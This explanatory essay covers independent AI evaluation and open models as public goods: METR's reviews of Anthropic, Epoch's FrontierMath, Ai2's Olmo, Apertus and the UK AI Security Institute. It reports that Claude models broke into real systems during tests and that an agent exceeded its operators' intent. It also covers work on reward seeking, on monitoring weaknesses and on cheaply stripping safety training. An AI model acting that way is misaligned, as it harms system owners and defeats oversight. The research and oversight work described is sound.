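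To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1 (both invented), the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

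A real model's results are less regular than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It therefore added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about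 3.3-fold when they double every seven months.

The same update included tasks that cannot be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not involved, welcomed the move towards more open-ended tests.

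METR's measurements are a good example of a public good. METR has put its analysis code and raw data online, so a government, a rival laboratory or a student can use the same figures. It keeps some of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Publishing the results while withholding some tasks is probably the best anyone can do with a test.

Anyone can pay to use a public model, so METR does not need a company's permission to evaluate one. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models with downloadable weights, without any company involvement. METR has published no comparable report on an unreleased model without the developer's help, and could hardly produce one.

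The time-horizon work is a fairly weak test of METR's independence. A long time horizon alarms people who worry about AI, but it is also good publicity for the company that built the model, so METR risks little by publishing one.

### What METR told Anthropic

Reviewing a company's own safety case is a harder test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) on several claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment undetected by Anthropic is very unlikely. Other claims are that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage.

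Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. That kind of reassurance does not last long when abilities are growing tenfold a year by METR's own measure.

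METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of that evidence would have been more reassured than METR was.

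Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is decent evidence that METR will criticise a company that could have blocked its review. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether the evidence was complete.

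Anthropic had by then started to give METR much more access, though the three reviewers did not have it for this review. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

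In November METR published its findings on a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

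The public sentence was defensible, but it gave a much firmer impression than the private one, and only someone with access could have caught the difference. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

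Readers had to take most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That may well be true, and it is an awkward case of the safety-capability problem that Blomquist and colleagues describe. METR's conclusions are a public good, but the redacted evidence behind them is a club good shared only by METR and Anthropic.

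However, METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The table compares the three arrangements.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public information | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently |
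| October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact anything; it redacted nothing |
| November assessment of Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information; it redacted most of the key evidence |

In these cases, the more METR saw, the less of it the public could read.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, had a different problem because it took a company's money. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, many written by outside mathematicians. The best models could solve under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support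 for the first time.

Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

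In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%. The result doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time, and Epoch used a different selection of problems. But when a company has seen the answers, outsiders first have to rule out cheating, and a verbal promise gives them little evidence. OpenAI's competitors had no such access, which also made comparisons between companies less trustworthy.

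Epoch afterwards prepared 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. Both changes are sensible, and neither required Epoch to refuse company money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Both came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, so Epoch may now have to think harder about its independence from one donor than from one company.

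The dispute makes METR's refusal of company money look wise, but the payment was only part of the problem. If Epoch had disclosed it on the first day and kept the solutions to itself, the result would have been an ordinary commissioned test.

An evaluator's legal form matters less than these terms, because clients can stop paying for tests and developers can withdraw access whether the evaluator is a charity or a company. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consultancy with shareholders, as an evaluator. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims and deception, started in London in 2023 under a charity's sponsorship and has examined unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

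### Can an evaluator be useful and on good terms?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside.

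The criticism about authority is correct, because METR can't fine Anthropic, halt a training run or insist on staying in the building. The staffing criticism also has merit, since METR lists about two dozen technical staff and has to cover several companies. The accounting comparison is a little unfair, because METR has said it does not claim to have audited anyone. But a company can benefit from seeming to have been audited, whatever the evaluator calls its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors when he promised to admit them.

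Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but a team that works at Anthropic's desks and on its hardware, with permissions it issues, is operationally dependent in a fairly literal sense.

The reply is that an evaluator without access would know very little. The difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates is one example, and the incidents that the company disclosed in 2026 are another. In July it described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, which staff found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They noticed the set because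 they were assembling records to share with METR, which hadn't yet examined anything.

METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both. No outsider could responsibly do this without the company's invitation.

Some softening seems likely, because METR has admitted to it, but it seems modest so far. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about an earlier report while calling the evidence inadequate, and the two autumn reviews followed the same pattern. An honest evaluator would produce this pattern if the risk was low and the evidence was thin, and so might an evaluator that had learned that companies will tolerate criticism of their methods but not of their conclusions. Three reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A review that found the risk was high, and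 what happened to METR's access afterwards, would be far more informative.

Publishing more of the evidence is probably the best protection against softening. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity when she argued, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape control. In accounting, an auditor's signature is meaningful because it rests on agreed standards. Without such standards, a reader who sees only the verdict is relying on six people's judgement, and other experts can't correct their mistakes.

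Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including the risk that an evaluator will leak. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, which cover its funding and its relationships with laboratories as well as technical secrets. It still had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

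### What a legal right of access would change

Outside evaluators' access still depends mostly on companies' goodwill. Anthropic and other companies pledged in a 2026 White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge leaves each company free to choose the evaluator and the terms.

A statute could take each of the four decisions away from the developer. A regulator, or an evaluator acting for it, could choose the model, including one that the company uses only internally. It could set the dates, demand documents under threat of a fine, and decide in advance what the company may redact and who settles disputes about redactions. The silent exit would no longer be possible. A legal right to access would also reduce the pressure that METR described in its pilot, because evaluators would have much less reason to soften their findings if harsh ones couldn't lose them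 access.

The European Union already has part of this. Its AI Act lets the European AI Office evaluate general-purpose models in certain circumstances and appoint independent experts to do the work. METR has a contract to give the office technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks, so the office with the legal power at least has access to METR's expertise. But the Act applies to models on the European market, and a company might keep its most worrying model for its own use, where the Act wouldn't apply.

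A legal right of access would not settle who pays the evaluator or where its staff socialise. An evaluator that works for the state, as the UK AI Security Institute does, may also come to depend on ministers instead of companies. The right would not guarantee that the public learns anything, either. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, have strong rights to see a bank's records, but US law keeps most of their findings confidential. Under an AI law copied from banking, evaluators could know much more than METR does now and publish less. To produce a public good, the law would have to include a duty to publish, with narrow exceptions, and let someone other than the company decide when those exceptions apply.

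## Ai2 and fully open models as public goods

Anthropic could redact most of METR's evidence because Anthropic owned it. Outsiders can avoid that problem by studying the Olmo language models, which are built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Ai2 publishes their weights together with the training data, the code and copies saved during training. This makes them fully open, whereas most "open" models from companies come as weights alone.

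Ai2's models are also much weaker than the ones METR examines. In 2026, Ai2 lost several of the people who built them, and its main funder was reportedly losing interest in paying for more models.

### One founder's money, and what came after it

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. His company Vulcan funded it at first, and his estate did later. Ai2 is a charity under American tax law, but its staff can start companies. Apple bought one spinout, Xnor.ai, in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire.

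In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA backed a five-year, $152 million Ai2 project to build open AI models for scientific research. Ai2 said the project would help ensure "America's leadership in AI", so this is another case of a government funding a global good for national reasons.

NVIDIA's motive is probably simpler. Everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, so a company that sells chips gains from free models even if its competitors use them. This makes NVIDIA a little like the large member in Olson's privileged group.

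### What changed in 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of donations.

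Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Ai2's former chief operating officer, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's models for images and text. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive and still held the post around September, according to AI Engineer, a directory of AI organisations.

Most of Ai2's support now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. All of Ai2's programmes for 2026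 were already funded.

If the unnamed sources are right, Ai2 has lost some of its funding independence without any action by an AI company. An institute with an annual grant can choose its own questions, but when it has to submit proposals, the funder chooses among them. Salamon called this kind of funder control paternalism. The fund may still be making a sensible choice, since a donor who cares about climate or health could easily conclude that a slightly better open model is a poor use of $50 million.

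In November, Google granted Ai2 about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Ai2 will use the grant to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. This fits the reported direction, but one grant is weak evidence of a trend, and in a May interview published by Ai2 (2026), Clark still named the science of how models behave as the first of his priorities.

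OpenAI's nonprofit faced the same computing costs and sold claims on future profits to pay them. Ai2 has so far accepted falling behind and kept its control and openness, but it has still lost researchers.

### What the extra files are for

Outsiders can already do a lot with weights alone. METR, for instance, tested three Chinese models without asking their developers. With the training data and the saved copies, outsiders can also study where a behaviour came from.

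| What an outsider can do | Closed model, paid access | Weights only | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test its answers | Yes, while the owner allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Examine its internals and retrain it | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for a cause | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat part of the training with one thing changed | No | No | Yes, with enough computing |

The newest release in the family is Olmicro, from 30 November 2026. Its five base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the models saved at regular points in training. Researchers can use them to find when an ability first appears, or to restart training from a chosen point with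 different data.

Ai2 trained all five models with the same recipe, so researchers can also study the effect of size. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points.

A university could manage the computing needed to train these models. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight NVIDIA chips, or 192 chip-hours. The largest takes about a week on 128 chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost $5, training would cost about $1,000 for the smallest model and $108,000 for the largest. A small model comes closer to being a public good in practice than a huge one with the same licence, because it takes so few chips to use.

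### Tracing a fault to its examples

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did the most useful safety work published so far with Olmo's training data. It studied preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is labeled "preferred" and the other "rejected", and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs, so nobody can read them all and work out what they teach in combination.

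Goodfire's method uses preference pairs to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, before a full training run. The researchers applied it to Dolci, the preference dataset that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Training on Dolci improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

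The researchers traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer did not. They then changed the data and retrained the model. Goodfire says the corrected data improved both safety and performance. According to Ai2, the method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, an effect that no safety test would have looked for.

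Goodfire could have measured the weaker safeguards with only the weights, but it needed the training data to find the examples responsible and show that changing them helped. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis and Ai2 wants people to use its models, so both have a reason to praise the result. Anyone who doubts it can get the same data and repeat the analysis, which readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic cannot do.

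Training data is just as useful for ruling out a cause. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined why language models favour certain brands. The researchers searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for recommendation requests. In those, the preferred answer named the model's favourite brand three times and the rejected answer once. Preference training had changed the models' choices, but hardly any of the examples mentioned the brands, so the brand bias must have come from something less direct.

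*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) examined the far larger body of text from the first stage of training. It sorted the text into 576 groups by topic and format and estimated how strongly each group influenced Olmo 3's scores on different tests. Reasoning about people and reasoning about science drew on clearly different groups. Making the model unlearn the influential material lowered the corresponding test score more than unlearning randomly chosen material did, which is partial evidence that the estimated influence was real.

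Saved checkpoints let outsiders repeat experiments that would otherwise need a company's help. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported a way to detect whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to put pleasing its grader ahead of the task. The method needed copies of one model from different stages of its training, which only the developer has for a closed model. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training course project, applied the method to Olmo 3's public checkpoints and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo 3 may be too small, or its training too different, to show the effect.

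### How far behind?

Clark said in May that Ai2's projects "show that you can be open and still operate at the frontier". This is hard to reconcile with what Hilf said in March, unless Clark meant the frontier of open research.

Olmicro compares well with models of its size. Its largest version averages 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly larger model trained on more than twice as much text. Both are far less capable than the models METR measures. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the flagship family of that name dates from November 2025, and the larger version of its December update has 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 did not match the best models in the world at the time, and even a model that did would be far behind now, because METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year.

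The gap in spending suggests that Ai2 won't catch up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing. The NSF and NVIDIA project comes to about $30 million a year. Even $2 billion a year is about 66 times as much.

### A Swiss model and the case for public AI

Apertus is the closest state-funded equivalent to Olmo. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data and code are public, like Olmo's. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training.

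A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same calculation for the largest Olmicro, with 5.27 trillion tokens, gives about 8.5 × 10²² floating-point operations, so Apertus took roughly 74 times as much compute. Switzerland could train Apertus without money from a billionaire or an investor because it already had a supercomputer for science. A weakness of this arrangement is that a model soon goes out of date if it isn't retrained, and researchers in other fields need the same machine.

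Apertus comes close to what campaigners call public AI. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines this as publicly accessible AI models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It describes several possible forms, including a "public option" that competes with private services, a national agency similar to a health service, and library-like organisations that help people use a range of models. Joshua Tan, who co-wrote the paper, was the lead maintainer of the service that offered Apertus to people outside Switzerland when it came out.

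Public AI and open AI are different. By this definition, Olmo is open but not public, since a private charity governs it. A government could also run a public model and keep its weights secret. The model's answers would be free to citizens but still rival, so the state would be giving away a private good, as it does with hospital beds. There is nothing wrong with that, but it needs a budget that grows with the number of users, whereas offering a model for download does not.

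Vincent and colleagues offer two main reasons for a government to build AI rather than only regulate it. Building gives officials practical experience they can't get by writing rules for other people's systems. It also gives citizens a direct claim on how the system works, whereas public consultation about a private model leaves the final decision with the company. They acknowledge that the biggest risk is that people will ignore a public model unless it is good, or at least competitive with private ones. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a sizeable model, but not that most people would choose it over a better one from a company. Even Ai2, with all its experience, has found it hard to keep up.

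They also suggest that even an unpopular public model could serve as a platform for science. Olmo already meets this much easier standard.

### A certificate that no AI system had received

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank started in 2019, certifies open technology that can help poorer countries. Its standard has nine requirements, including an approved open licence, clear ownership, documentation, respect for privacy law, relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and a design that anticipates and prevents harm. At the start of 2026, the register held 241 certified goods, mostly open software.

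In July 2026 the United Nations University published *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a study of how the standard fits AI. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and rules, interviewed experts from governments, companies, universities, charities and the UN, and then surveyed 37 people to see whether the interview themes held more widely. The Asian Development Bank, a member of the alliance, commissioned and paid for the study.

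The university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes in a foreword that no AI system had received formal recognition under the standard, but the executive summary says that "very few" meet it. The alliance revised the standard for AI in 2025, and by late that year it had only a handful of submissions under tentative review.

Stinckwich and colleagues think requiring open training data may be part of the reason. A hospital that builds a diagnostic model usually can't publish its patients' records. They want the alliance to treat openness as a matter of degree, with some data available only through controlled access. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, takes the opposite view. Under its 2024 definition of open-source AI, a system either grants the required freedoms or doesn't qualify. Recognizing degrees of openness would help the hospital,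 but it would also help companies that want credit for releasing very little.

Olmo and Apertus publish their data, so the standard's data requirement can't be what excludes them. But a general-purpose model has no obvious connection to a particular development goal, and the rule about preventing harm is awkward to apply to any language model. Goodfire found, for example, that Ai2's own preference data made Olmo more willing to answer dangerous questions. The openness that the standard rewards made this discovery possible.

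Interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs a separate definition. Of the 20 who answered the question, nine wanted one, four opposed it and seven preferred to extend the existing definition. Survey respondents rated free access without interference from third parties highest, at 4.70 out of 5, and being free of charge lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated being free of charge higher than the others did. With 37 respondents split by region, these differences are only suggestive.

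The study's most important distinction is between an open licence and real access. Marwala points out that a system with an open licence can still be out of reach for most people, because the data, computing and expertise needed to run it are somewhere else. He reserves "public good" for what actually benefits people. An economist would still call the model file a public good, and say that these people lack the private goods needed to use it. Either way, a government or donor who wants poor countries to benefit has to pay for those resources as well as the model.

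### A release that nobody can take back

No one can be excluded from a public good, including people who want to misuse it. Ai2 can't offer Olmo to a university while withholding it from a fraudster, and it can't recall copies people already have. By August 2026, people had downloaded Ai2's models and datasets more than 50 million times.

Safety training does not solve this, because users of an open model can remove it. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a single graphics chip and less than $200. Somebody could presumably also use Goodfire's method in reverse, to find and drop the examples that teach a model to refuse. Olmicro's base models have not been trained as assistants, so they have no such training to undo. They are safe to release mostly because they can't do much, which was also METR's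 main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

Vincent and colleagues want public AI to limit misuse mainly by governing how developers create a model, because it is hard to monitor what people do with one on their own machines. The obvious way to do this is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is probably harder to undo than safety training, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. But a fully open release includes the training code, which makes teaching it somewhat easier.

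Defenders of release answer that criminals can already download stronger models, so a 2.7-billion-parameter model adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to do harm. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view of open weights in general, finding too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommending that the government keep monitoring them. The benefits to weigh against the risk are Goodfire's repair of a real safety fault, the replications, and the fact that no supplier can cut off users in poorer countries.

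For the models Ai2 has released, the defenders clearly have the better argument, but that argument weakens as models improve. The government's 2024 judgement concerned much less capable systems than today's, and Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI paused its most advanced training when its agents misbehaved, but nobody can pause a model that many people have already downloaded.

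Comparing a new model with those already available also has a flaw when every developer relies on it. Suppose each release scores only 5% higher on a hypothetical capability scale than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say it has added very little, yet after 15 releases the best open model scores about twice as high (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Somebody has to judge the total increase, but nobody is currently responsible for doing so.

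The risk of releasing a model depends mainly on how capable its weights are, while much of the scientific benefit comes from the data, code and checkpoints. A small model released with all of these, like Olmicro, therefore gives researchers a lot for very little risk. The models companies usually publish are powerful and come as weights alone, so they tend to carry more risk and offer researchers less.

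Small models are enough for some questions in safety research. A bad preference pair, for example, probably distorts a large model's training in much the same way as a small one's. Other behaviours, such as scheming against a grader, may appear only in systems far more capable than Olmo, and vigji's negative result is consistent with this. Researchers who want to study those behaviours will need fully open models much closer to the frontier, which would also be the most dangerous to release.

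## The UK AI Security Institute as a state provider and funder

Some dangerous behaviours may appear only in models far more capable than Olmo, and a government has a better chance than most outsiders of testing such models before their release. In 2023 Britain set up a state body to do this. That body, the AI Security Institute, now has more than 100 technical staff and a taxpayer-funded budget. Since 2025 it has also run a fund for outside researchers, which accepts money from AI companies.

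### Why a state would do the work itself

Taxation is the standard answer to free riding. If the ten developers in the earlier example won't pay for enough shared research, a government can tax all ten and pay for it. This justifies public funding, but not state-run research, because the government could give the money to universities or to METR instead of employing researchers itself.

Governments also need the findings for their own decisions. A minister could ask a developer whether its new model threatens hospitals, but, much like Hansmann's family choosing a nursing home, would have no way to check the answer. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe. Government scientists can also work with secret intelligence about criminals and hostile states, which a charity is unlikely to receive. A recent interim director, Adam Beaumont,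 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Britain also has commercial motives. When the UK government launched the institute's research fund in July 2025, it argued that lack of trust was one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, see AI testing as a promising industry in itself and cite an official estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to the country by 2030.

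People in other countries can benefit from the research whatever Britain's reasons for funding it, but a country that considers only its own gains will fund less research than would be best for the world.

### An institute without a ministry

Rishi Sunak's government turned a temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

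The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described the £60 million as maintaining current operations, although it was a 9% cut before inflation. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends it over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

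METR, by comparison, raised commitments of about $71 million (roughly £53 million) in six months, though donors may pay that over several years. The state's financial advantage over a successful charity is smaller than one might expect.

The institute is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it without changing any law. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) contrasts this with continental Europe, where laws fix the structure of ministries and such a change might take years. Two months after the abolition, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been placed elsewhere, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still described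 it as part of DSIT.

This doesn't seem to have stopped the testing, and the £120 million came afterwards. But a charity, unlike the institute, owns its name and bank account.

### Seventeen days without new models

The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). The agreements are voluntary, and no British law requires a company to hand over a model.

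In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official's explanation began "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model before the White House changed its mind. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access 17 days after the request was first reported.

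The institute depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies' goodwill, so even an excellent relationship with Anthropic would not have been enough in September.

A British statute could solve only part of this problem. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. They also noted that most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. If Parliament banned the sale of untested models in Britain and the US government then forbade a company to share one, Britain would lose the product without learning anything about it.

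People also disagree about whether the institute should hold such powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make it a regulator, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. A separate regulator could hold the powers and use the institute as its laboratory, which would probably preserve some of that trust. But companies would still know that a bad test result might lead to a fine, so they might be less candid.

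### Hacking tests, free software and secrets

The institute studies how much AI can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as intended, and how people could keep control of a model that doesn't. Other teams work on how AI influences people's views and how to make society more resilient.

In May 2026 the institute published an estimate of how fast models are improving at cyberattacks, using a method similar to METR's but with only cybersecurity tasks. According to the AI minister's statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*), the length of task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above the trend.

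At that rate, a model family that could complete one-hour tasks at the start would complete 12-hour tasks 18 months later. The institute's previous estimate, from December 2025, was a doubling about every eight months, at which it would reach tasks of less than five hours in the same period. Progress may have sped up, but two estimates made about half a year apart could also differ because the testers used different models and tasks. Test tasks also tend to lack a security team that would notice an intruder, so they measure skill more directly than danger to a well-defended company.

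Narayan also mentioned in the statement that the institute had reported an incident of its own, in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators intended. A state laboratory, like the companies, can cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent.

The institute's best example of a public good is Inspect, its free software for running AI tests. Institutes in several other countries use it, as do independent evaluators. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its own evaluations.

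Like METR, the institute keeps the details of many tests confidential so that developers can't train on them. It also withholds companies' commercial secrets and anything that could harm national security. When it published results for five models in 2024, it identified them by colour instead of by name.

The institute has good reasons to withhold some findings. Developers can fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might itself be dangerous. But anonymous results put little pressure on the company whose model did worst, and customers can't use them to choose a safer product. Findings shared privately with a developer are a club good, even though taxpayers paid for them, and the public benefits only if the developer acts on them.

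### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the institute's pooled fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million and had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026. *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute) lists 16 backers.

| Kind of backer | Backers |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Canadian AI Safety Institute, Australia's AI Safety Institute |
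| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

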